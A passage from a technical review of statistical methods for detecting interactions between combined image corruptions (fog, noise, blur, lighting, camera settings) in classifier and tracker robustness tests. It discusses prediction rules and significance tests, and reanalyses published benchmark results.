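Adding the drops is the right rule for decisions that depend on the number of mistakes. Suppose a manufacturer can afford quieter sensors for only half of its cars. Removing the noise gains 15 correct answers per 100 images in clear weather (80% to 95%) but 20 in fog (70% to 90%), so the sensors should go to cars in the foggy region. The difference between those gains is the 5-point interaction. Comparing odds would wrongly favor the clear region, because removing noise multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.75 in clear weather and by only 3.86 in fog. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument for removing asbestos from smokers' homes first.

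Multiplying retained shares has a basis in probability. Demidenko and Miller (2019), in *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence*, derive the rule for two drugs that kill cells. If the drugs act independently, drug B kills the same fraction of drug A's survivors as it would kill of untreated cells, so the surviving fractions multiply. Some cells die without any drug, so Demidenko and Miller divide each surviving fraction by the survival rate in an untreated control group. For a classifier, the clean images are the control group, and an image "survives" a corruption if the classifier still labels it correctly.

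This derivation's second assumption is that individuals sensitive to A are no more likely than others to be sensitive to B, which *Acute toxicity of the fungicide captan to honey bees* describes as often overlooked. If every bee that survived pesticide A would also survive B, adding B would kill no more bees, and the pesticides would seem to weaken each other. This assumption probably fails for photographs too, because a small or half-hidden bus is hard to recognise in any condition. If every photograph that failed in fog also failed under noise, accuracy under both could stay at 80% without either corruption affecting the other.

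In *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, Dey and Koops (2021) note that adding effects means assuming the opposite, that individuals sensitive to one stressor are insensitive to the other. They know of no evidence for this assumption.

The log-odds rule fits the assumption that corruptions lower a hidden score and the label changes once the score falls too far. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates the idea with memory. Two influences whose effects on memory strength add exactly can appear to interact when a researcher looks at the share of items recalled, because the curve linking strength to recall is not straight. Similarly, the same drop in score removes few of a classifier's correct answers when accuracy is near 95% and many when it is near 50%. The rule's weakness is that nobody knows the true shape of the curve linking score to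 accuracy, and the log-odds curve is mostly a convenient choice.

A tester can make this choice unknowingly when using statistical software. Ordinary logistic regression tests for interaction in log-odds, while an analysis of the logarithms of the accuracies tests the retained-share rule. Dey and Koops warn that researchers often miss this.

The safest approach is to choose a main rule before testing and also report the other rules' predictions, because these can differ widely. Dey and Koops recommend comparing results with a range of rules. For two stressors that kill 30% and 11% of a population on their own, their five rules predict mortality from 30% to 78%. When they reanalysed 121 experiments on animals and plants, 54% of the results fell within the range of the five predictions, but only 29% were within five points of simple addition.

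Classifiers A and B from the opening example had the same clean, fog and noise accuracies as the classifier here. A's 75% on the compound set is exactly what adding the fog and noise drops predicts. B's 50% is 15 points below even the log-odds prediction, so the evidence for an interaction in B hardly depends on which prediction rule is used.

The choice of rule matters less in two other situations. At mild severities, the predictions almost coincide. With accuracies of 95% clean, 94% in fog and 93% under noise, the predictions for the combination are 92.0%, 92.0% and 91.6%. The second situation is a crossover, where a corruption lowers accuracy in one condition and raises it in another. For example, brightening might lower accuracy from 95% to 90% on normal images but raise it from 80% to 93% on dark ones. According to *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep*, a change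 of scale can create or remove non-crossover interactions. It cannot remove a crossover, because any scale that keeps accuracies in the same order also preserves the direction of each change.

### Predictions near the floor

The rules differ most when each corruption is severe. Suppose clean accuracy is 95%, but the classifier scores only 40% in heavy fog and 30% under heavy noise. Adding the drops of 55 and 65 points predicts an accuracy of −25% under both corruptions together. Multiplying the shares of clean accuracy retained under each predicts 12.6%, and adding the changes in log-odds predicts 1.5%.

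No classifier can score −25%, so under the additive rule every possible result would look as if the corruptions weakened each other. Replacing the negative prediction with zero does not solve this, because measured accuracy cannot fall below zero and so can never reveal extra harm. *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems* makes this replacement for quantities that cannot be negative, such as the abundance of a species.

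Guessing causes a similar problem for the other rules. With ten equally common classes, random guesses are right 10% of the time, so a prediction of 1.5% is also unrealistic. A tester can correct for the guessing rate g by replacing each accuracy p with (p − g)/(1 − g) before applying the retained-share rule. The three accuracies become 94.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%, the rule predicts 7.8%, and converting back gives 17.1% instead of 12.6%. The correction assumes that the classifier guesses evenly across labels when it fails, but many classifiers choose a few labels more often than the rest.

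Lower severities are a better remedy. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* keeps even its harshest level above chance, because comparing parts of a model is not very informative once they all produce random output. For a compound test, it is sensible to choose severities that keep the additive prediction well above chance. In the example with 90% accuracy under fog and 80% under noise, that prediction is 75%, which leaves plenty of room for the measured accuracy to fall below or above it.

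### New failures and rescues

The four accuracies don't show which photographs the classifier mislabels, so in the main example the share it labels correctly under both single corruptions can be anywhere from 70% to 80%. Of every 100 photographs, it mislabels 10 when fog is the only corruption and 20 when noise is. If no photograph is in both groups, it mislabels 30 at least once and labels the other 70 correctly both times. If the 10 mislabeled in fog are all among the 20 mislabeled under noise, it labels 80 correctly both times.

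A new failure is a photograph that the classifier labels correctly under each corruption alone but incorrectly under both together. A rescue is one that it labels correctly under both together but incorrectly under at least one of them alone. The accuracies fit together as follows:

accuracy under both together = share correct under each alone − new failures + rescues.

If the share of images classified correctly under every corruption applied alone is 77%, the drop to 70% could come from 9 points of new failures less 2 points of rescues, or from 7 points of new failures and no rescues. If the share were 70%, there might be no new failures. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) similarly counts the images that an old model labelled correctly and its replacement gets wrong after a software update.

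Here is one full set of results that fits the example. The last column is the photograph's contribution to the additive interaction, which is both − fog − noise + clean, with a right answer scored as 1 and a wrong answer as 0.

| Clean | Fog | Noise | Both | Photographs per 100 | Contribution of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | right | 68 | 0 |
| right | right | right | wrong | 9 | −1 |
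| right | right | wrong | right | 1 | +1 |
| right | right | wrong | wrong | 12 | 0 |
| right | wrong | right | right | 1 | +1 |
| right | wrong | right | wrong | 2 | 0 |
| right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 | +1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −5, which matches the five-point gap in accuracy. The nine new failures lower the total, while the two rescues and the two photographs that fail under either corruption raise it. Adding the drops counts each of the latter two photographs as lost twice, although the classifier can only get it wrong once. The additive interaction therefore understates the new failures here by almost half.

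The table also allows a check on the retained-share rule's assumption that failures in fog and under noise are unrelated. If they were, 75.8 of the 95 photographs classified correctly when clean would also be classified correctly both in fog and under noise, with each corruption applied separately. The actual figure is 77, so the two kinds of failure overlap slightly more than expected by chance.

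New failures matter to anyone who will use the classifier, but they do not prove that one corruption changes the effect of the other. Suppose that on a clean photograph of a bus, the classifier's score for "bus" leads the next-best label by 10 units. Fog and noise each reduce that lead by 6 units. The classifier is then right under either corruption alone and wrong under both, even though the two effects only add up. A tester who saves the scores can check for this by applying the same sum (both − fog − noise + clean) to the leads. A result near zero for most of the new failures suggests accumulated damage, at least on the scale of the network's scores.

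### Same photographs, same noise

To count new failures, a tester needs the same photographs in all four cells. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, require identical images for comparing errors one by one, although their order does not matter for a fixed classifier. With a different sample in each cell, the tester could still estimate the four accuracies, but could only say that between 70% and 80% of photographs would be classified correctly both with the first corruption alone and with the second alone.

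A classifier may get a borderline photograph right with one draw of random noise and wrong with the next. Suppose that fog has no effect, and that 10% of the photographs have an even chance of being classified correctly under any draw. If the noise-only and compound sets use different draws, the classifier will get a quarter of those photographs right in the noise-only set and wrong in the compound set, and another quarter the other way around. The tester would count 2.5 points of new failures and 2.5 points of rescues, all due to chance.

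Reusing the same draw in both sets removes this effect. Setting one seed at the start of the program may not be enough, because generating fog first uses up some of the random numbers and changes the noise that follows. Each corruption needs its own seed for each photograph. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* makes this easy for its six sensor faults by writing each as a fixed function of the image and a seed.

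Results from one draw may be peculiar to that draw, so the whole design is worth repeating with several. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the benefit for language models, whose answers to the same question can vary. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times halves it. More repeats can never reduce it by over two thirds in this case, because the choice of questions still adds variance. Repeated noise draws should help less than this, since most photographs are classified correctly or incorrectly on almost every draw, and adding photographs is then a better use of computing time.

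A second run of the noise-only set with new draws is useful for another reason: it shows how many labels change through chance alone.

### How one corruption can strengthen another

Some interactions arise in the image, before the classifier processes it. For example, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a sign might have a dark symbol with a pixel value of 0.3 on a background of 0.7. The useful signal is the difference, 0.4, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. Reducing the contrast to 40% of its original value shrinks the difference to 0.16.

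| Processing | Difference | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.08 at full contrast | 0.40 | 0.080 | 5 |
| Contrast cut to 0.4, then noise of 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.080 | 2 |
| Noise of 0.08, then contrast cut to 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.032 | 5 |
| Noise of 0.2 at full contrast | 0.40 | 0.200 | 2 |

Noise added after the contrast cut is as large relative to the signal as noise of 0.2 at full contrast. If the noise is added first, the contrast cut shrinks signal and noise equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 5.

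This can produce a large interaction in a classifier that copes well with low contrast, such as one whose preprocessing normalises the images. Suppose it scores 95% on clean images, 95% with reduced contrast, 88% with noise of 0.08 and 60% with noise of 0.2. If the contrast is reduced first and noise of 0.08 is added afterwards, it should score about 60%. All three rules predict 88%, because reducing the contrast does no harm on its own, so the interaction is about 28 points under each rule. It should disappear if the noise is added before the contrast is reduced.

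A tester can check this explanation by adding a set with noise of 0.2 at full contrast. If accuracy on this set matches accuracy on the compound set, the lower signal-to-noise ratio is probably the cause.

Fog reduces contrast too. In the depth-aware fog formula used by Kar and colleagues, 61% of the light from a sign 10 metres away gets through moderately thick fog. Sensor noise of 0.08 in that fog is as large relative to the signal as noise of 0.13 would be in clear air.

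Blur can have the opposite effect. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours divides independent noise by three (the square root of nine), so noise of 0.2 falls to about 0.07. Broad areas such as the sign's background keep their brightness, while fine detail disappears. If blur follows noise, some photographs may become easier to recognise than with noise alone, and the tester will count these as rescues. If noise follows blur, as in a camera with poor focus, the blur removes detail and the noise stays at full strength.

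The two orders are thus different tests, and a report should state which one it used. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2022) varies the order, for example by rotating small photographs before adding noise in one test and after adding it in another.

### Fog, darkness and noise together

The crossed design for three corruptions, each present or absent, has eight cells. The figures below are invented but keep the earlier results for fog and noise.

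| | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, light | 95% | 80% |
| Fog, light | 90% | 70% |
| Clear, dark | 92% | 68% |
| Fog, dark | 85% | 50% |

Each pair of corruptions has a two-way contrast, which is the pair's additive interaction when the third corruption is absent. The contrast is −5 points for fog and noise, −2 for fog and darkness (85 − 90 − 92 + 95), and −9 for darkness and noise (68 − 92 − 80 + 95).

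Fog, darkness and noise alone cost 5, 3 and 15 points, so adding the drops predicts 72% for all three together. Including the two-way contrasts lowers the prediction by another 16 points, to 56%. The measured accuracy is 50%, and the remaining −6 points are the three-way contrast. With F, D and N for the three corruptions and a for accuracy, the formula is

three-way contrast = a(FDN) − a(FD) − a(FN) − a(DN) + a(F) + a(D) + a(N) − a(clean).

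The three-way interaction is the change in a two-way contrast when the third corruption is added. The contrast for fog and noise is −5 in the light and −11 in the dark (50 − 85 − 68 + 92), so the three-way interaction is −6. The result is the same whichever pair of corruptions the tester starts with.

The other rules have three-way versions, which also use all the cells except the last. The retained-share version predicts 58.0% and the log-odds version predicts 56.3%. The 50% is below both predictions, so this three-way result depends less on the choice of rule than the two-way result for fog and noise did.

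A three-way interaction can occur even if no pair shows one. For example, if every photograph's correct label leads by 10 units and each corruption reduces that lead by 4, any two corruptions leave a lead of 2 and accuracy does not fall. All three together make every prediction wrong, which testing only pairs would not reveal.

### A chi-square test for independence

With five severities for each of three corruptions, there are 75 pairs to compare with their predictions. Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, propose a single test for all of them. *TestifAI* is a framework for testing classifiers under combined changes to images or text. The 15 single-corruption results supply a prediction for each pair by multiplication. For example, accuracies of 90% and 80% predict 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If m is the measured accuracy of a pair, r the predicted one and N the number of images, the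 test statistic is

χ² = sum over all pairs of (m − r)² / [r × (1 − r) / N].

The denominator is the variance that chance would produce if r were the true accuracy. Each term should therefore average about 1 if the corruptions act independently, and the tester compares the sum with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per pair. Arif and colleagues also specify that the sample size N must exceed 9 times the larger of r/(1 − r) and (1 − r)/r, which is 171 images for a predicted accuracy of 95%.

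If the test finds no dependence between pairs of corruptions, they suggest treating combinations of three as probably independent too and calculating accuracy on them by multiplication. They do not report the test's results for their own benchmarks, where they instead use a learned model to predict accuracy on untested combinations.

The test has a serious flaw because its product rule omits the division by clean accuracy. If clean accuracy is 95% and two corruptions have no effect, accuracy is 95% in all four cells, but the rule predicts 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% for the combination. With 10,000 images, this one pair adds 256 to the sum, when anything above 3.84 would be significant on its own, so the test would classify two harmless corruptions as dependent.

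The error grows as clean accuracy falls. One *TestifAI* benchmark has a clean accuracy of 82.2%, so for two harmless corruptions the rule would predict 67.6% when the accuracy should stay at 82.2%. The error can also hide real interactions. In the fog and noise example, the uncorrected prediction is 72%, only 2 points above the measured 70%, while the corrected prediction is 75.8%, which is 5.8 points above it. Dividing by clean accuracy, as Demidenko and Miller do with their control group, removes the error.

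The test also treats each prediction as a known value, although it comes from measured accuracies, which have their own errors. In the corrected example with 10,000 images, the test assumes a standard error of 0.43 points for the gap between measurement and prediction, whether or not the four cells used the same photographs. If they used different photographs, the true standard error would be about 0.65 points, and a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so about 20% of the time. If they used the same photographs, with results as in the table of eight patterns, the true standard error would be about 0.34 points, and the test would be too conservative.

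The 75 terms are not independent either. The result for fog at severity 2 enters the predictions for ten pairs, so a chance error in that result affects all ten. *TestifAI* also applies every combination to the same dataset, so a batch of unusually hard photographs would affect many cells at once. The sum may therefore vary much more or less than a chi-square distribution with 75 degrees of freedom.

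Even a repaired version would have limits. Squaring the gaps removes their signs, so a large total could mean more harm than predicted, less harm, or some of each. With enough images, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. With 1,000 images, a single pair near 76% could differ from its prediction by more than 2.5 points and still not be significant, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that corruptions act independently.

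### Resampling by image

An estimate of each interaction with a margin of error is more informative. For the additive contrast, the standard error is easy to calculate if the cells are independent. Add up p × (1 − p)/N for the four accuracies and take the square root:

√[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / N].

This gives 0.7 points with 10,000 images per cell and 2.3 points with 1,000. The interaction of −5 points is clear in the larger test, but in the smaller one the 95% interval runs from −9.4 to −0.6, so the interaction could be large or negligible.

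Using the same photographs in all cells usually narrows the interval. The tester calculates each photograph's contribution, as in the table of eight patterns, and divides the standard deviation of the contributions by √N. For those results, the standard error is 0.36 points with 10,000 photographs and 1.1 points with 1,000. The interval for 1,000 photographs narrows to between −7.2 and −2.8.

The three-way contrast is harder to measure because it combines eight accuracies. If the errors in those accuracies were independent, the contrast's standard error in the example would be 1.1 points with 10,000 images and 3.4 points with 1,000. With 1,000 images, a contrast of −6 points would not be distinguishable from chance.

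Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages because a formula is enough. Resampling is useful for the retained-share and log-odds rules, though, because their predictions are not averages. The tester resamples whole photographs, as when comparing two classifiers, and keeps all noise draws of a photograph together. For each resample, they recalculate the accuracies, then the predictions, then the gap between measured and predicted accuracy for each combination.

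Each resample recalculates the prediction from the single-corruption accuracies, so the interval includes the prediction's uncertainty. Resampling keeps all results for a photograph together, so the interval also accounts for the test sets sharing images. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) use the same principle in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* to compare the errors of people and networks, resampling both sets of answers to an image as a pair. They found that their measure became biased in small samples when accuracy was near 0% or 100%, which is another reason to avoid extreme severities.

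Twenty frames of one sign from the same video are not independent, so the tester should draw whole videos instead of single frames. In Miller's examples from language tests, accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Among 75 pairs with no interaction, about four would appear significant at the 5% level. The honey bee study tested one dose of a fungicide with three doses of an insecticide and used Holm's correction. This compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For 75 pairs, the first threshold is 0.00067.

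In the bee study, the pesticides strengthened each other at some doses but not at others. The interaction between corruptions may likewise change with severity, so a classifier's result for fog at level 2 and noise at level 3 may not hold at other levels.

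## What experiments with combined corruptions have found

Few papers on combined corruptions publish all the clean, single and combined scores needed to check whether the corruptions interact. The most complete set comes from object tracking in drone video, which is a different task from image classification.

### Rain, blur and noise in drone video

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions*, tested 12 trackers, programs that follow one object from frame to frame. Their benchmark, UAV-C, applies 14 single corruptions and four combinations to 193 drone videos, at low, medium and high severity. The combinations are made from rain, defocus blur and Gaussian noise, always applied in that order because it is the order in which they arise when a camera records an image. A tracker's score is the share of frames in which its box overlaps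 the true box by at least a threshold amount, averaged over all thresholds from no overlap to a perfect match.

Averaged over the 12 trackers, the score is 63.1% on clean video, 61.1% in rain, 54.4% with defocus and 50.4% with noise. Applying the three prediction rules to these averages gives:

| Combination | Measured | Add the drops | Multiply retained shares | Add changes in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
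| Rain and defocus | 51.1% | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| Defocus and noise | 40.3% | 41.7% | 43.5% | 41.5% |
| Rain and noise | 38.7% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 48.3% |
| All three | 31.0% | 39.7% | 42.1% | 39.5% |

The damage seems to accumulate when rain is combined with defocus, or defocus with noise, since both scores are within 1.5 points of the additive and log-odds predictions. Rain with noise, however, scores about 10 points below all three predictions, and every tracker falls short of the additive prediction, by 7.3 to 12.5 points. Rain lowers the score by only 2 points on clean video but by nearly 12 on noisy video.

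The low score for all three corruptions together seems to come mostly from this one pair. Including the additive interactions of the three pairs lowers the prediction to 27.4%, slightly below the measured 31.0%.

For the two pairs without a large interaction, adding the drops or the changes in log-odds fits better than multiplying retained shares, but the data can't show which of the first two fits better. Only adding the drops applies exactly to averages over severities and trackers, so the columns for the other two rules are approximations.

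Liu and colleagues report that combinations do more damage than single corruptions, but they don't test why rain and noise are so harmful together. The simulated rain may lower contrast, which would make noise added afterwards more harmful. Adding the noise before the rain would test this. A general fault in the software that adds noise is less likely, because the result for defocus with noise was close to the prediction.

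There are two reasons for caution about the 10-point gap. First, eighteen corruptions at three severities would give 54 versions of each video, but UAV-C has 51, so at least one of the averages must cover fewer severities than the others. Second, a tracker that loses its target in one frame may follow the wrong object for the rest of the video, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. A slightly harder video can therefore make a tracker fail on many frames, and the gap may not carry over to classifiers.

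### Shifted and rescaled traffic signs

Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, report classification scores for changes in geometry instead of image quality. They trained two networks to recognise 43 types of German traffic sign, with 99.0% and 97.4% accuracy on ordinary test images. They then shifted the images, rescaled them, or did both.

Their score is stricter than accuracy. It covers only the images that a network already labels correctly, and an image counts as robust only if no shift within a set range changes the label. In their example, 94.7% of images were robust to shifts, 93.0% to rescaling and 85.5% to the two combined.

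The clean score is 100% by definition, so adding the drops predicts 87.7% and multiplying the shares predicts 88.1%. (The log-odds rule doesn't work here because a score of 100% has infinite odds.) The measured score is 2 to 3 points below both predictions.

If the combined search includes every shift without rescaling and every rescaling without a shift, an image that fails under one change must also fail under the combination, so there can be no rescues. Between 2.2% and 7.5% of the images must then be new failures, which fail only when both changes are applied. However, the combined search tries many more versions of each image, so it has more chances to find one that fails. A gap in this worst-case score is therefore weaker evidence of an interaction than the same gap in average accuracy.

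### Networks that have seen each corruption, but never two together

Mason and colleagues tested whether a network that has learned to handle each corruption separately also handles combinations. Their six corruptions were reduced contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. They applied each corruption at one fixed severity and did not train any network on combinations.

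The 160 test combinations consisted of 30 with two corruptions, 40 with three, and 30 each with four, five and six. The researchers tested every possible pair in both orders. For longer sequences, they included every set of corruptions but only a sample of the possible orders. One dataset had 47 classes of handwritten characters, another had 10 classes of everyday objects, and the third had the faces of 388 people.

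They compared three training methods:

- Ordinary training used the clean and corrupted images together.
- Contrastive training also rewarded the network for describing an image in the same way internally whichever corruption it had.
- The modular method first trained a network on clean images and froze it. It then trained one extra component per corruption to turn the network's internal description of a corrupted image back into that of the clean one. For a combination, the researchers switched on the component for each corruption present.

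On single corruptions, all three methods nearly reached the ceiling, which is the accuracy of a network trained and tested on clean images. Ordinary and contrastive training scored far above chance on pairs of corruptions and fairly well on triples, but rarely above chance on five or six. Contrastive training was only slightly better than ordinary training, and it beat the modular method only on pairs in the face dataset, by a marginal amount.

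Accuracy fell to about chance, a larger loss than accumulated damage would cause under any of the three rules. If each corruption alone barely lowers accuracy, every rule predicts a small loss for six together. But the networks had trained on each corruption, so the experiment shows only that learning to handle noise and blur separately does not teach a network to handle images with both. It doesn't show that noise and blur would interact in a network trained on neither.

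Some of the longer combinations may also have made the object unrecognizable, and people did not check the images. Inverting the colours and rotating the image loses no information, because both changes are reversible. Ordinary and contrastive training still fell short of the ceiling on this pair, as they did on every other pair, so lost information cannot fully explain the shortfall.

The results provide less evidence about robustness to weather and lighting than the total of 160 combinations suggests. A road camera does not encounter inverted colours, quarter turns or swirls, and a handwritten N turned by 90 degrees can look like a Z. Only eight of the combinations (six ordered pairs and two ordered triples) consist entirely of contrast, blur and noise. Every combination of four or more corruptions includes at least one of the artificial changes.

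The modular method's lead also depends on the random seed. The researchers ran each dataset with three seeds, chose the most instructive one for the main results, and put the full results for the others in an appendix. With a second seed, the modular method did better on some combinations of object photographs but substantially worse on faces. Most of this variation came from where in the network the training procedure placed each component. Placement hardly affected accuracy on single corruptions but greatly affected it on combinations, so validation on single corruptions was a poor guide to the best position.

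Mason and colleagues also tried undoing each corruption in the image itself, with one restoration network per corruption. This approach did badly on pairs and triples, partly because it was sensitive to the order of the restorations, but it often beat the other methods on longer combinations. Like the modular method, it needs a list of the corruptions present.

### Does training on combinations help?

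One possible remedy is to train on combined corruptions. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (Dai and Berleant) tests this with three older networks (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-19) on small photographs of everyday objects. Dai and Berleant made 69 test sets, one clean and 68 corrupted. The paired corruptions combine salt-and-pepper noise with either Gaussian noise or a rotation of up to 60 degrees, applied in both orders. They trained each network in nine ways: on clean images, on one of four single corruptions, or on one of four pairs.

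For every trained network, Dai and Berleant report the mean accuracy over all 69 sets, the lowest and highest accuracy, and the coefficient of variation:

CV = 100 × standard deviation of the accuracies / mean accuracy.

A low CV means accuracy varies little between test sets. Averaged over the three networks, the CV was 2.94% after clean training, 1.82% after training on single changes and 1.42% after training on pairs. Mean accuracy was 88.31%, 87.10% and 87.36%, respectively. Training on pairs made the networks more consistent than clean training did, but not more accurate on average. According to the abstract of a later version of the paper, training on pairs improves both robustness and accuracy, but the 2021 figures show a clear gain in mean accuracy only for AlexNet.

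A classifier can also have more stable accuracy, as measured by the CV, and still be less accurate on every test set. ResNet-50 had a CV of only 0.12% after training on salt-and-pepper noise followed by Gaussian noise, compared with 2.56% after clean training. But its accuracy across the 69 sets ranged from 81.72% to 82.18%, while the clean-trained version never fell below 85.46%.

The study tested pairs of changes at several strengths and in both orders, which is enough to test for interactions, but the published summary pools the pairs with the single changes. Readers can work out only an upper limit on the extra harm from combining changes. AlexNet with clean training scored 92.08% on the clean set and 83.18% on the worst one, so no pair can have lowered its accuracy by more than 8.9 points beyond the additive prediction. Even the full results would cover only noise and rotation, because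 the study left out weather, lighting and blur.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) comes closer to real conditions. Its method first trains an image generator on unlabelled pictures to change one condition, such as brightness or snow. To simulate two conditions at once, it passes an image x through two generators in turn:

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ).

Here δ is a short list of random numbers that varies how the change looks. The classifier then trains on its ordinary images plus three altered copies of each. The generators never train on images that combine the two conditions, and the only such images the classifier trains on are generated copies.

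The table compares this with ordinary training. The first row uses naturally bright, high-contrast photographs of house numbers, and the other four use pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Test condition | Ordinary training | With composed generators |
|---|---|---|
| High brightness, high contrast | 54.9% | 67.2% |
| High brightness, low contrast | 13.6% | 49.9% |
| Brightness and snow | 53.3% | 58.3% |
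| Brightness and fog | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| Low contrast and fog | 8.4% | 23.2% |

The method helped in all five cases, by 5 to 36 points. The experiments did not include a network trained with the same two generators applied to separate images. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether composing the generators added much or whether the gains came from more varied training images.

These figures can't show an interaction either, because the table has no matching results for single conditions. Other experiments in the paper test single conditions, but under different circumstances. In one of them, ordinary training gave 8.7% accuracy in fog. Comparing that with the 50.3% for brightness and fog would imply that brightening foggy images raised accuracy by 42 points, which is implausible. The paper's traffic-sign tests, on CURE-TSR, also cover one condition at a time.

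Low contrast with fog is nevertheless a pair worth testing properly, since fog reduces contrast too.

### Photographs with crossed light and camera settings

All the corruptions so far, apart from the house numbers, came from software. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, produced theirs with a camera. They displayed 1,000 test photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lights on and off, using every combination of three sensor sensitivities (ISO), three shutter speeds and three apertures. These 27 manual settings under two lighting conditions gave 54,000 pictures. They also took five automatic exposures of each photograph in each light. The dataset, ImageNet-ES, has a fully crossed design on the same photographs.

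The highest ISO amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest, the slowest shutter lets in 250 times as much light as the fastest, and the widest aperture lets in about 10 times as much as the narrowest. The brightest combination of settings therefore produces an image about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, ignoring the sensor's limits. Baek and colleagues point out that some pictures lost the features needed to recognise the object.

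None of the 27 settings counts as "no corruption", so the prediction rules have no clean score to start from. But the data still allow a simple check: does switching the light have the same effect at every camera setting? For ResNet-50, the published accuracies are:

| Camera settings | Lights on | Lights off |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate manual settings | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Least accurate manual settings | 4.5% | 6.2% |
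| Automatic exposure | 34.4% | 30.0% |

At one manual camera setting, switching the light changed ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.7 points. If the light had the same effect at every setting, the accuracies at the best settings would also differ by 11.7 points, but they differ by 0.5. At the worst settings, the difference is in the opposite direction. The effect of the light therefore depends on the camera setting, so the two interact.

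The conclusion does not depend on which rule is used. If a constant ratio of accuracies or a constant change in log-odds were large enough to produce an 11.7-point difference at one setting, it would also produce a clear difference at the best settings. The 11.7-point difference is the largest of 27, so chance has probably inflated it somewhat, but with 1,000 photographs per setting, chance is unlikely to explain most of it. The largest differences for three other networks were between 14.9 and 18.2 points. Under automatic exposure, the largest differences for all four networks were between 2.4 and 4.4 points.

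Optics partly explains this interaction. A high ISO helps a picture that would otherwise be too dark and ruins one that is already bright, so the effect of each setting should depend on the others. ImageNet-ES doesn't test whether fog makes sensor noise more harmful, because it has no weather. Its screen also produces its own light, so turning off the room lights doesn't leave the object in darkness.

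Baek and colleagues also found that robustness to software corruptions did not carry over to these pictures. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to a network's training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training on some ImageNet-ES pictures without AugMix or DeepAugment gave 55.8% accuracy on ImageNet-ES.

### Printed pictures and a result that did not carry over

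A successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, replaces the screen with printed photographs, which reflect the room's light as real objects do. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced it to test Lens, a method that chooses the camera setting at which the classifier is most confident. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a study of vision-language models, reports that the dataset has 192,000 test pictures, taken under six lighting conditions with the same 27 manual settings.

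If the best camera setting depends on the scene and the light, a method such as Lens should beat ordinary automatic exposure. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested whether it does in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (November 2026). They reprinted 20 of the source photographs and photographed the prints in four setups that differed in print size and camera zoom. They used five light levels, the same 27 manual settings and 12 classifiers.

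| Pictures | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, same 20 photographs | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Lens beats automatic exposure by more than 20 points on the released pictures but is slightly behind it in all four new setups. The reversal also appears in individual models. On the released pictures, OpenCLIP-h, which learned to match images with text, scored 42.7% with automatic exposure and 72.5% with Lens. In the first new setup, it scored 80.7% with automatic exposure and 78.0% with Lens. Automatic exposure also led on real objects, 62.5% to 51.4%, but that test had only four objects under three lights.

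Yuan and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suggest, among other possibilities, that a camera measuring the whole frame may set its exposure for the white area around a small print, which would leave the print too dark. If so, part of the large benefit from sensor control would come from how the benchmark photographed its prints. The cameras, lenses and lighting also differed, so this explanation remains a guess.

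The best setting seems to vary from picture to picture in the new setups. In the first setup, the best single setting for all pictures gave 55.2%, while choosing the best setting for each picture and classifier gave 79.2%. The 79.2% is too optimistic because each setting was chosen from 27 results after seeing the answers, and some of those results will be lucky guesses.

The four setups also cross print size with width of view. With the large, zoomed-in print as the clean condition, accuracy under automatic exposure is 87.6%. A wide view alone lowers this to 86.3% and a small print alone to 60.9%. For a small print in a wide view, the three rules predict 59.6%, 60.0% and 58.2%, but the measured accuracy is 53.9%, 4 to 6 points lower. This gap would make sense, since a wider view lowers accuracy only a little while the picture still covers many pixels, and more once it covers few. But with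 only 20 photographs, one that every classifier gets wrong in every light would move the average by five points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

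## Covering many combinations with few tests

ImageNet-ES needed 54 versions of each photograph, and a fourth camera setting at three levels would have raised that to 162. Testing every combination of n corruptions requires ℓⁿ test sets, where ℓ is the number of levels of each corruption, including "none".

| Corruptions | Three levels | Six levels (severities 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
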